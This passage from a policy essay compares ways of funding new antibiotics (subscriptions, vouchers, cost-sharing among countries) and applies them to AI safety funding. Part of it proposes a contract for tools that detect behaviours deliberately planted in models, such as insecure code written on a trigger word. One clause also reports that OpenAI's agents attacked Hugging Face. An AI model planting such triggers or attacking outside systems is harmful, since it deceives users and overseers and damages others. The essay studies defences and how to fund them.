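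In the pilot, 19 months passed between the deadline for Shionogi's competition and the start of its contract. The new scheme will have taken at least 27 months. Scoring was supposed to be quicker than modelling, so something else must have caused part of the delay, but the government has not explained it. Drugs that qualified for the pilot could apply for the new contracts, but Shionogi's pilot contract reached the end of its published term in June 2025. The NHS would have had to extend it to avoid a gap of 18 months or more before a new contract.

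NHS England is preparing another tender. Its notice *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme* (2026), first published in June and updated in August, concerns payment to NICE for further work. According to the fuller text on Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts, NICE will finish the evaluations, help design the next tender and write a "lessons learned document". The guidance had suggested opening the scheme to new drugs about once a year, but a company whose antibiotic was too late for the 2024 round has had no chance to apply since.

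### How much money a new antibiotic needs

The imaginary antibiotic would require a somewhat smaller fee than the $260 million a year for ten years that Evans and colleagues calculated. If the fee replaced all its sales, and the company still had to pay for the launch and make the same quantity, the company would need about $190 million a year. If the fee came on top of sales, $150 million a year would be enough.

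The top fee in England is £20 million, or about $26 million at the exchange rate Pink Sheet used, which is a tenth of what Evans and colleagues think a company needs. The other three UK nations can add to it. NHS England estimated the whole scheme at £1.896 billion, or £118.5 million a year over 16 years. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* gives England's budget as £100 million a year. If the other nations add to the top fee in the same proportion, a top-band drug would earn nearly £24 million, or about $31 million.

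A fee of this size may be enough, because no single country of the UK's size has to cover the whole cost. That depends on what other countries pay and how much of the development others have already funded. If grants had paid for everything up to the end of Phase 1, the imaginary antibiotic would need only about $250 million at launch, or $40 million a year for ten years. The UK's top fee would cover about three-quarters of that annual amount, and the lowest fee, about $8 million a year from the whole UK, would cover a fifth.

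The fee is worth much less to a company that has not begun laboratory work. A top-band contract in England that lasted ten years would be worth about $160 million at launch. But the drug has only about a 6% chance of reaching launch, and the money is ten years away, so the contract adds about $3.4 million to the project's value at the start, while the company expects to spend $22 million.

### Sweden, Japan, Canada and Italy

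Sweden started earlier than the UK, with the smaller aim of keeping antibiotics available. In 2020 its Public Health Agency began a pilot that guaranteed companies a minimum yearly income on five antibiotics. Hospitals bought the drugs as usual, and the state paid the difference if sales fell short (last row of the first table). Companies had to keep a stock ready for quick delivery. The agency concluded that the scheme had improved access to the drugs, which companies may not otherwise launch in a country with few resistant infections. The guarantees were a few hundred thousand dollars per drug each year, enough to keep a drug on sale in Sweden but far too little to pay for research.

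Japan has also offered a guaranteed income, beginning with cefiderocol in 2023. Italy instead set aside up to €100 million a year from 2025, within its fund for innovative medicines, for antibiotics against resistant infections. This money helps hospitals afford the drugs they use, but companies' income still depends on sales.

Companies do not sell some important antibiotics in Canada, a problem similar to Sweden's. The Canadian government planned to begin a pilot in autumn 2026 that would pay companies to bring these drugs to Canadian hospitals. Fortier and Gold, in *Beating Antibiotic Resistance Takes New Policies, Not Just New Drugs*, argue that the payment should not depend on sales at all. They cite an expert panel that put Canada's fair share at $14.5 million to $18 million a year for each drug, presumably in Canadian dollars. They also warn that paying more for finished drugs leaves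 Canada dependent on foreign makers, and want the government to build its own capacity to discover and manufacture antibiotics.

### The European option

Countries that join the EU's voluntary subscription would buy an antibiotic together and guarantee the company revenue or a volume of purchases for several years. Their payments can be wholly or partly independent of sales, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, a statement from a German network that campaigns for antibiotic funding. A guaranteed volume separates payment from sales less fully than a fee does, because the company still earns more if countries order beyond the guarantee.

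The network says that the scheme's success will depend on its design, funding and scope. Governments keep control of their own health policy, so each will have to decide whether to join and find the money. The network asked the German government to start national talks on this within days of the law's adoption. A country that stays out may still benefit if the others' payments keep a new antibiotic on the market. Countries would have the same reason to stay out of the voucher scheme, but the EU gives them no choice because the extra year of protection applies in every member state.

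### Why the American bill has stalled

The largest proposal is the American PASTEUR Act (Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions to End Upsurging Resistance), which would let the federal government sign subscription contracts with developers of important new antibiotics. The version introduced in 2023 offered between $750 million and $3 billion for each drug, from a total of $6 billion. Over ten years that is $75 million to $300 million a year, so a contract near the top of that range would meet Evans and colleagues' estimate without help from any other country. The total would pay for two drugs at the highest price or eight at the lowest.

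Legislators first introduced the bill in 2020, and Congress had not passed it by August 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. The cost is probably a large part of the reason. A priority review voucher needed no money from Congress, while this bill would commit billions of dollars to drugs that doctors will try not to use. Members who vote for the money would see few results before the next election. They would also have to trust officials to tell an important antibiotic from one that is merely new, when most antibiotics win approval by showing they are about as good as older drugs.

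Supporters compare the price with the cost of doing nothing. Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimated that multidrug-resistant infections in hospital patients cost the American health system $5.7 billion a year, nearly as much as the total cost of the 2023 proposal. But new antibiotics would remove only part of that cost. A narrower bill in August 2026, the Stop Superbugs Act, would have the NIH's research network help companies recruit patients for antibiotic trials, which would make development cheaper without increasing sales.

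The government meanwhile buys some antibiotics directly. In April 2026 BARDA signed a contract with Shionogi for cefiderocol, the drug in the British pilot. The contract is worth up to $482 million, including a $36.9 million order for the drug itself. The rest would pay for an American factory and further studies, among other things. Such contracts give companies money that doesn't depend on hospital demand, but BARDA signs them to prepare for biological emergencies, so a company whose antibiotic treats an ordinary infection can't count on one.

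### Paying for drugs that already exist

Pfizer and Shionogi had finished developing their drugs before the pilot began, so the fees cannot have caused that research. The same will be true of every drug in the 2024 round, because a company can apply only if its product has been approved or should be within about a year. Critics can fairly call the fees a reward for past work.

The usual reply is that investors judge future markets by what buyers have paid. Paying for an existing drug shows that the fee is real and keeps the drug in supply, which sales failed to do for Iterum's Orlynvah. The reply is convincing only if a company starting today can predict what it will earn in ten years. The NHS reviews the fees and criteria every year and commits for only three years at a time. A company with a top-band drug can be sure of £51 million, but the remaining £73 million over ten years depends on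 decisions the NHS has not made. This is a mild form of the hold-up problem that AMCs are meant to prevent.

Drug companies make the same complaint. The Office of Health Economics, a research body with roots in the industry, warned in 2023 that the criteria, scores and contract length would deter investment because they were hard to predict, and that the two lower bands would not lead to more research. The ABPI, the drug companies' trade association, asks the NHS in *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment* to clarify its long-term commitment and to tell developers early how their products might score. Companies gain from longer and larger contracts, so their view of what is enough should be discounted somewhat, though the arithmetic supports them on the lower bands.

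The opposite objection is that the NHS may overpay for drugs of modest value. The NHS says its lowest band is for antibiotics of relatively low clinical value, which are still worth something because a contract controls how people use them. That control may not be worth £5 million a year if hospitals already restrict new antibiotics. The NHS can reply that the worst drugs get nothing, and that it can lower a drug's band or stop paying. It could also spend its limited budget on the top band. £100 million a year would pay for five breakthrough drugs in that band or twenty drugs in the lowest.

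Nobody has yet shown that the scheme achieved its aims. Rebecca Glover, who studies antimicrobial resistance at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, wrote in *The Lancet* in November 2023 that the pilot had no robust public evaluation and no measures of success set in advance. NHS England expanded the scheme anyway. In June 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, praised the subscription model as world-leading, but its report *Antimicrobial resistance* found that the government had made very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people and was not open enough about its results. The government had spent more than £560 million on its antimicrobial resistance programme over four years, or about £140 million a year, so the subscriptions could become one of the programme's largest costs.

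An evaluation could soon check whether hospitals always received the drugs they ordered, whether doctors used them only for suitable infections, and whether companies launched antibiotics in the UK that they had not planned to sell there. Any effect on research would take much longer to appear and would be hard to trace to one country's fee.

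## Sharing the bill among countries

Britain's subscription fees can't get new antibiotics developed unless other countries pay too. Each of those countries has a reason to wait, because a company that develops a drug with British money will probably sell it elsewhere.

### A game with ten countries

Suppose ten equal countries are considering a reward fund for new antibiotics. The fund needs $1 billion and would be worth $300 million to each country, or $3 billion in all. A country that paid the whole bill would lose $700 million. If all ten split it equally, each would pay $100 million and come out $200 million ahead.

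Suppose first that the benefits are proportional to the money raised. Each country's $100 million then produces $300 million of benefit, but only $30 million goes to the country that paid, so it loses $70 million by paying, whatever the others do. Now suppose instead that companies will start work only if the full $1 billion is committed. The table shows one country's gain or loss in each case, in millions of dollars.

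| Other countries that pay | Benefits grow with each payment: it pays | It stays out | Nothing happens unless all ten pay: it pays | It stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −70 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Eight | +170 | +240 | −100 | 0 |
| Nine | +200 | +270 | +200 | 0 |

Without the threshold, staying out is always better by $70 million. With it, a country that trusts the other nine to pay does best to pay too, because nobody gets the drugs unless it does. A country that doubts that all of them will pay still does best to stay out. If the fund returns the money whenever it falls short, the −100s become zeros and a country can never lose money by pledging.

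The threshold has to be tight, though. If nine payments were enough, every country would want to be the tenth.

*Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe*, a review of ways to pay for antibiotics, describes a proposal close to this design, a yearly revenue guarantee that EU members could choose to join. Ideally, the countries that joined would make up more than 90% of the EU's population or GDP (national income). If the 90% were a binding condition, Germany, France and Italy could each block the scheme by staying out, because each has more than a tenth of the EU's GDP. They could use that power to demand better terms for joining. A small country could stay out without blocking the scheme, as long as all the countries outside it together made up less than 10%.

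### Three ways to split the cost

*Incentivising New Antibiotics* (Brassel, Firth and colleagues, 2023), a report funded by the British drug industry's trade association, discusses dividing a reward among countries by their need for antibiotics, their share of the antibiotics market or their GDP. Charging by need would send the biggest bills to the countries with the most cases of resistant infection, whether or not they could afford to pay. Charging by market share would cost most for the countries that already spend the most on antibiotics. Brassel and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, prefer GDP because it reflects ability to pay.

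The GDP rule leaves open which countries belong to the group and how to measure GDP. The table applies several versions of the rule to one reward of $363 million a year for ten years. That is the middle estimate in *Bridging the fair share gap for antibacterial innovation* (Goh, McEnany, Outterson and colleagues, 2025). The estimate assumes that grants have already paid half the preclinical costs.

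| Rule | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, paid by the G7 and EU (Goh and colleagues) | 40.6%, $147 million | 40.4%, $147 million | 6.0%, $22 million |
| GDP at 2021 exchange rates, same group | 45.8%, $166 million | 34.0%, $123 million | 6.4%, $23 million |
| GDP, paid by a wider group that includes China | 28%, $103 million | 22–27%, $80–98 million | 3.8%, $14 million |
| Share of the world market | – | – | 2–3% (England only), $7–11 million |

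The first two rows differ because Goh and colleagues seem to have used GDP figures adjusted for price differences between countries, which raises Europe's share. The third row combines two sources whose groups may not match exactly. Brassel and colleagues doubt that all of the G20 would pay, so the lower figures are optimistic.

The market share in the last row comes from pharmaphorum's *Assessing the global applicability of the UK's 'Netflix'-style subscription model for antibiotics*. If England's top fee of £20 million a year were 2.5% of the world's payment, a top-band drug would earn £800 million a year, nearly three times the target. England therefore offers much more for top-band drugs than a market-share rule would require.

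### Who is paying their share

A top-band drug would earn about $31 million a year from the whole UK, well above the $22 million share. A second-band drug would just reach that share, and drugs in the two lower bands would fall short. Goh and colleagues conclude that the UK is on track. However, they assumed that the pilot contracts paid the maximum, because the actual fees are not public. The permanent scheme had also awarded no contracts by June 2026.

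The United States has no subscription scheme, but its hospitals have paid a lot for antibiotics through ordinary purchases. Ceftazidime–avibactam, one of the two drugs in the British pilot, was launched in 2015. Outterson (2025) calculates that if the United States had guaranteed its share of the drug's income from then on, it would have had to add $219 million to sales in the first three years and only $25 million in the next seven. Sales eventually brought in the money, but a small company like Achaogen would have been bankrupt by then.

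Italy reached its target for both pilot drugs without any such scheme, probably because resistant infections are common there. Canada and Japan would have owed their full share for ceftazidime–avibactam every year. The pilot drugs are the two best-selling recent antibiotics, so the gaps for a typical one would be larger. Real income was also probably lower, because the sales figures do not deduct confidential rebates.

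Whether the EU is paying enough depends on whose target one uses. *An assessment of EU Proposals for AMR Incentives against Europe's fair share* (2023), from the European drug companies' trade body, EFPIA, valued an exclusivity voucher at $440 million and a proposed revenue guarantee at up to $510 million. The total of up to $950 million for each antibiotic was below the paper's fair share for Europe of $1.43 billion.

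That share is 34% of $4.2 billion, the estimated cost of a subscription that replaces all of a drug's sales. A voucher does not replace sales, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. The European Commission had started from a reward of $2.5 billion, and the proposals would have covered 34% of that, or $850 million. But the law the EU adopted in November 2026 allows only five vouchers, and the joint subscription has no guaranteed budget.

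### Pledges without amounts

In 2017 the G20's leaders called for work on "practical market incentive options", and NHS England's *The Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023) cites that call in support of the British scheme. G7 health ministers backed incentives for antibiotics at four successive meetings from 2021 to 2024, and the United Nations did so in 2024. But by May 2024 the UK was the only country to have followed up on the G7's 2022 pledges, according to the Global Coalition on Aging's *Report Urges G7 Countries to Commit to Incentives for Antibiotic Development* (2024).

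Italy has since created its €100 million fund. IFPMA (2025), which represents drug companies worldwide, praised Britain and Italy but called progress uneven, with many countries yet to start. In October 2026 ministers were still discussing how to meet the UN commitments. Fletcher (2026) reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that action lagged far behind them.

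The review *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* found 28 pull incentives, 20 of them already in place, in seven countries and the EU. This count overstates the response because the 20 include broad measures such as priority review vouchers, which began long before the G7 pledges, and small ones such as Sweden's.

The pledges did not say how much each country would pay or make one country's payment depend on another's, so they left every number in the game's table unchanged. A government that did nothing lost only some credibility, and a different country hosts the G7 each year.

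Governments set up the Global AMR R&D Hub after a call from the G20. Its online dashboard tracks research investments, incentive schemes and antibiotics in clinical trials, so a government can check what others are spending before it commits its own money. A G7 progress paper submitted to Germany's Bundestag sets out features that national schemes should share, such as payments that are separate from sales and spread over several years. The Hub does not collect contributions, so it can reveal free riding but cannot stop it.

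The sums are small for rich countries. The American share of the $363 million reward is about 0.0005% of American GDP. A WHO expert group once recommended that governments spend 0.01% of GDP, twenty times that proportion, on research for the health needs of poorer countries. Most governments had not met the target when *Delinking Investment in Antibiotic Research and Development from Sales Revenues* reviewed the options for antibiotics.

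### Reasons to pay anyway

The ten countries in the game were equal, and none gained enough to pay alone, but real countries differ greatly in size. In *G7 investments in new antibiotics would pay off for everyone*, Towse and Bonnifield estimated what each G7 member and the EU would gain from a programme that produced 18 new antibiotics over 30 years. They counted deaths from infections with six kinds of resistant bacteria and the cost of treating those infections, and split the programme's $38.9 billion cost by GDP.

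Multiplying each member's share of the cost by its estimated return gives a benefit of $495 billion for the United States, about $240 billion for the EU and about $106 billion for Japan. Any of the three would therefore gain even if it paid the whole bill alone. Canada and the UK, with benefits of about $32 billion and $28 billion, would not. Paying alone would still be worthwhile for the United States if its estimated benefit were twelve times too high.

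If these figures are even roughly right, free riding cannot fully explain why the United States has no scheme. Timing may explain more, because most of the benefits come in the later decades. Over the first ten years, only the United States and the EU would gain by paying alone. The estimates also assume that the money produces 18 useful drugs, which legislators may doubt.

Governments also get some of their research money back more directly. High-income countries provided $71 billion for global health research between 2007 and 2023, and about 90% of it went to institutions in high-income countries, mostly in the funder's own country, according to an Impact Global Health study reported in *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* (Ravelo, 2025). These grants pay local scientists and build up local laboratories whether or not the drug succeeds.

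The study projects $387 billion of economic impact in the United States from American spending. That figure is a weak argument for funding global health in particular, because grants for cancer research would also have paid American scientists. But this domestic benefit may help explain why governments give grants more readily than rewards. A reward goes to whichever company succeeds, which may be foreign. Britain's pilot paid an American company and a Japanese one.

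Neither kind of self-interest explains the pneumococcal vaccine fund well, because the children it protected lived in poor countries. Snyder told Statecraft that individuals helped bring the coalition together. The economists behind the idea had connections to the Gates Foundation and several finance ministries, and officials in Italy and Britain pushed their governments to join. It also helped that the idea spread during an economic boom, when countries had aid money to spare. He couldn't say why Russia took part.

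The donors' shares followed no formula. Italy promised more than Britain, which has the larger economy, and the United States, Japan, Germany and France were not donors. A few willing donors can therefore start a fund without waiting for agreement on fair shares, if the total is small enough for them to cover. But this success depended on particular officials and a good year for budgets, so it would be hard to repeat.

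### The same problem in AI safety

Several governments pay for AI safety research, but they have no agreed rule for dividing the cost. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, charities and companies such as Anthropic. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme on safe machine learning with money from Open Philanthropy. An international network of government AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, lets members coordinate their research and testing but does not charge them contributions.

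These sums are tiny compared with the antibiotic rewards. If the G7 and EU had split the £15 million by GDP, Britain would have owed less than £1 million. A single government can easily afford a programme of this size, so fair shares matter less than they do for antibiotics. They would matter more if safety research needed large amounts of computing.

A country can use an antibiotic as soon as it can buy it, but an AI safety method protects people only if the companies that build AI systems adopt it. A government in a country with no large AI company may pay for good research and then depend on foreign companies to use it.

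Rivalry between countries adds another difficulty, because some safety research also makes AI products better, as training on human feedback did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project costs $100 million. Publishing the result would prevent $80 million of harm in each of two countries and give each country better products worth $40 million. The table shows how much a country that pays gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

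| | No rivalry | Each counts the other's commercial gain as its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| One country pays for everything | +20 | −20 |
| The two split the cost | +70 | +30 |

Without rivalry, either country would pay the full cost if it had to. With rivalry, neither will pay alone, although both still gain by sharing the cost. Stronger rivalry can prevent even sharing. If each government counted every dollar of its rival's commercial gain as a loss of two dollars, splitting the cost would leave each $10 million worse off by its own count.

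Research with no commercial use avoids this problem, because publishing it gives the rival no advantage. Without the $40 million, splitting the cost is worth $30 million to each country, however intense the rivalry. Model organisms of misalignment and much work on multi-agent safety have little commercial use, so rivals might find it easiest to share the cost of research that companies neglect. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that neither government wants the other to have.

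## Which payments would work for AI safety

Drug funders usually struggled to raise enough money, but AI safety funders may soon struggle to spend theirs. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

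The OpenAI Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists disease research, jobs and community programmes among the foundation's causes. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, so it has to hire people to choose grants while it increases its giving.

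### Grants and the people who award them

Grants worked best in medicine when the funder could check progress in stages, another funder took over afterwards, and the funding lasted as long as the research. AI safety projects often produce results within months, so a funder can start with a small grant and renew it if the results are good, though long-term funding has been harder to find.

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of competitors paying together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in October 2023 with money from those companies and several charities. But the fund has only a little over $10 million, and the Forum writes in *AI Safety Fund* that the remaining money will go to narrow projects. The non-profit that ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over,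 so the companies' own association now awards money partly meant for independent tests of their models.

Britain's Alignment Project attracted far more applicants than it could fund. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million. AISI said that another round would open in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

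Private funders also run open calls. The charity Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a call for technical safety research.

Coefficient Giving now says it has more money than its staff can give away. Its technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and gave more than $140 million that year, about $47 million each. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026 and predicted that each new grantmaker would give out more than $30 million in their first year, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from that year. It had also closed an open call to give its staff more time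 to look for people to found new organisations.

Commenters on the post doubted that the shortage was so severe. One named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another funder hires people for a month or two to give away millions. Coefficient Giving replied that some of those groups wanted other donors, some could not use more money well enough to meet its standard, and some were waiting in its queue. Giving more to a known organisation therefore seems to take little staff time, while finding and starting new ones takes a great deal. The post was a job advertisement, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to stress how much each recruit would achieve.

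The shortage of grantmakers could get much worse. If AI safety received a tenth of Berger's $40 billion a year and each grantmaker could handle $30 million, funders would need about 130 grantmakers. Estimates of how many people now do this work seriously range from 30 to 60. Experienced researchers could fill the gap, but those who reviewed grants full-time would have to stop doing research. Panels that choose antibiotic projects had the same difficulty after the drug industry lost antibiotic experts.

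The money also depends on the industry the researchers are supposed to check. Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, led people to leave their jobs for AI safety work, but its money disappeared when the exchange collapsed. Funders can limit this risk by selling shares early and setting aside several years of payments.

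### Proposals to pay for results

Pull incentives could save grantmakers' time because the funder judges finished work instead of every applicant's plans. In 2026 several people proposed them for AI safety. Delaney suggested an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that stop a data centre from training new models. He also suggested yearly prizes for the best safety paper, perhaps limited to researchers outside the leading AI companies because they would care more about the money.

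Delaney had doubts about his own proposal. A large prize might draw people away from more important topics. Teams that kept their early results secret would repeat one another's work, although smaller prizes for partial results could reduce this if winners had to publish. The winner might also have done the research without the prize. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post thought that organisers overrate the size of the prize and underrate the work of finding entrants. In his view, a blog's book review contest had found more talent than some very large prizes.

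Another reader proposed paying for work that nobody had specified in advance. Ten successive juries would each consider the same ten years and, for each year, award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. The 100 prizes would cost $1 billion. The funder would not have to write technical conditions, but a researcher cannot predict what a jury will value ten years later, so the promise of a prize would fund few salaries today.

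One of the more ambitious proposals was for the OpenAI Foundation to spend a few million dollars defining results that matter, ask experts to put a price on each, and then commit billions in prizes. Investors would back the teams in return for a share of the winnings. The writer admitted not knowing how good additional grants would be, which matters because the prizes would compete with them for money. Teams would also pursue whatever the contract specified and might leave the field after collecting the reward.

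A third proposal combined a prize of at least $100 million, purchase subsidies for safety tools, and rolling bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results. It cited the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft and led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million. The average team spent nearly $4 million for a one-in-26 chance at the prize, worth about $385,000, so most teams must have had other reasons to take part, such as fame or the hope of a space business. Safety work that markets do not reward offers no such business prospect, so its funders should expect to pay much more of the cost. The proposal's author also admitted having little experience managing funds.

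The Center for Global Development's "AMC bank" would supply the institution that all these proposals lack. It would hold the money, write standard contracts and arrange checks. Its list of donor-ready projects covers pandemics, global health, American health costs and climate, but includes none in AI safety. The smallest project, for water sensors, would cost about $12 million. An AI safety commitment of $50 million would benefit from such an institution, because it might be too small to justify its own trust fund and would fall outside the development banks' mandate. It is still undecided who would host the bank.

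### A commitment to buy a detection tool

Finding behaviours that someone has planted in a model is one of the easier safety goals to specify, as Jane Street's $50,000 contest showed. The example below is an advance market commitment for that goal, and all its numbers are invented.

The judge starts with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and trains some of them to misbehave in particular circumstances. One of these might write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain city. The rest get the same amount of extra training on harmless material, so a tool cannot pass just by detecting that a model has been altered.

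| Term | Contract |
|---|---|
| Product | A tool that examines a model and reports any planted behaviour and its trigger, using no more than $5,000 of computing |
| Test | 100 sealed models, 50 with a planted behaviour and 50 without |
| Pass mark | Finds at least 40 of the 50 and wrongly accuses no more than 2 of the others, on two fresh sets of models |
| Judge | An organisation that neither builds AI models nor sells audits |
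| Price per audit | The customer pays $20,000, which covers the cost, and the fund adds $105,000 |
| Cap | 400 audits, or $42 million |
| Guarantee | If customers order fewer than 100 audits a year, the fund orders the rest and pays the full price, for up to $8 million more |
| Expiry | A tool must pass within two years, and payments end four years after the first pass |
| Retest | Every six months, on newer models |

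Before each test, the judge would publish a digital fingerprint of the answers, a short code computed from them. After the test, the judge would release the answers so teams could check that they still matched the code.

The size of the fund depends on how many teams the funder wants to attract. Suppose each attempt costs $5 million at the start and has a one-in-four chance of success. Successful teams share the orders equally and are paid in equal amounts at the end of each year from year two to year five. The last two columns show how large the fund must be for each team to break even.

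| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Fund needed if investors want 11% a year | Fund needed if investors want 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $29 million | $48 million |
| 2 | 44% | $33 million | $55 million |
| 4 | 68% | $42 million | $70 million |

With four teams, the fund would pay out $42 million about two-thirds of the time, or $29 million on average. Grants to the same four teams would cost $20 million. For the extra $9 million, the funder would not have to know who the four best teams were, and would get a tool whose maker had to keep it working.

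One weakness of the contract is that a tool can pass by luck. A tool that finds 70% of planted behaviours on average has an 8% chance of finding at least 40 out of 50. If 20 such tools entered, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one passed a single test. The second test cuts this to about 12%, but it also rejects many good tools. A tool that finds 80% on average would pass both tests only a third of the time, so a careful team would aim for about 90%.

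A worse problem is that the planted behaviours may differ from the ones people need to find. Suppose one real model in ten has a dangerous hidden habit that arose in training. If the tool found these habits as reliably as planted ones, a clean result would cut the risk from 10% to about 2%. If it found only a fifth of them, a clean result would cut the risk only to about 8.5%, but the company could still advertise that its model had passed. The funder could ask the judge to include behaviours that researchers have found in real models, although there may be too few of them for a fair test.

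The contract also depends on companies buying audits. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold in recent American state laws, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). To reach 100 audits a year, companies would have to run the tool about three times on each of those models. If they bought only 24 a year, the fund would have to order the other 304 over the four years, at a cost of $38 million. Most of those would have to be on open-weight models, because no company has to let the fund examine a private one. The guarantee protects the tool's maker from the poor forecasts that hurt the pneumococcal vaccine makers, but it also means that strong sales no longer show the tool is useful.

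The most likely winner is a large AI company, which may already have such a tool. In that case, the fund would pay for work already done. The company's rivals would also hesitate to run its software on their models. Banning large companies from the contest would avoid both problems but would exclude some of the best researchers. A compromise would be to let them enter for a smaller payment, on the condition that they publish the tool.

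The judge's work is expensive too. If each sealed model cost $10,000 to prepare, a set of 100 would cost $1 million, and two sets a year for five years would add $10 million to the total cost.

### Paying auditors to stay ready

A subscription suits a service that is valuable partly because it is available. Even in a year with few accidents, society needs investigators who can examine an AI company's systems within days of one, just as it needs antibiotics held in reserve.

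Suppose a team of 30 investigators costs $15 million a year, including computing, and charges $1.5 million per investigation. It would need ten investigations a year to cover its costs. In a year with only three, it would lose $10.5 million and probably lay people off, and they might not come back for the next emergency. A yearly fee of $15 million would keep the team together however few investigations it did.

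Who pays auditors matters as much as how much they are paid, because auditors who depend on AI companies' fees are tempted to be lenient. A government, a group of charities or a pool of company contributions could pay them instead, provided that no single company could cut off the money. Companies could contribute in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could choose the auditors.

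Like a full antibiotic subscription, a fixed fee gives the team no reason to do more, so the contract would have to test its work. It could require investigators to start work within 48 hours and to examine a few sealed models each year under the same rules as the detection tool. The funder could reduce the fee or replace the team if it failed too many of these tests.

England's antibiotic fees buy a drug that the company can supply, but an auditor can't do its work unless the AI company gives it access. OpenAI invited investigators in after the Hugging Face attack, but a company with more to hide might refuse. A subscription for audits therefore needs a signed agreement on access before any accident happens, or a law that requires access.

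Subscriptions also do little for research. Readiness fees would keep existing skills in use, and auditors might improve their methods, but the fees would not lead anyone to develop a new approach to alignment.

### What a safety voucher could buy

Vouchers need a valuable right that the government controls and can give away. Drug vouchers offer faster review or longer protection from generics, and neither has a close equivalent in AI. Companies in the United States can release a model without an agency's approval, so there is no review to speed up, and they do not rely on years of protection from generic copies.

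Legislators could create a safety review and then offer vouchers for exemption from it, but the vouchers would go to the models that most needed checking. A company that expected to pass an audit easily might save $2 million by skipping it. A company that expected the audit to uncover a fault and delay a product worth $50 million a week by four weeks would pay up to $200 million for a voucher. Drug vouchers are less dangerous because the FDA reviews the drug faster but applies the same standard of evidence.

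A government could avoid this problem by offering a right unrelated to safety checks, such as letting the voucher's holder connect a data centre to the electricity grid sooner. Other customers in the queue would then wait longer, much as patients wait longer for generics. The voucher would also help somebody build more powerful AI sooner, which many funders of safety research would not want. Paying the researchers in cash would be simpler.

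### Customers created by law

A law can create a market by making companies buy a service. Illinois did this on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public sees a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

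Voluntary schemes fail because a company can gain an advantage over its rivals by refusing to pay. The Illinois law avoids this problem by making every covered company pay. It applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, which in practice includes most of the large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and the Illinois House passed it 110 to 0.

The dispute was over who would do the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do them, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell 2026) describes the auditors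 as a profession that does not exist.

Both sides have a point, because the law requires only a limited kind of audit. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. An accounting firm can look for records showing that a company ran the tests it promised, but it has no recognised way to tell whether a model is hiding something. Guaranteed demand did not make up for missing science in American biofuels. The Illinois audits will likewise probably produce many compliance checks by 2028 but little new science, unless grants pay for it.

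A company can also make its audit easier by promising less in its framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain topics, such as how the company decides that a risk is too high, but lets the company set that threshold. The penalty is up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

The market for audits will be small at first. If eight companies each paid $2 million a year, auditors would share $16 million. That is about enough to fund the one emergency team described above, but auditing and emergency work need different skills.

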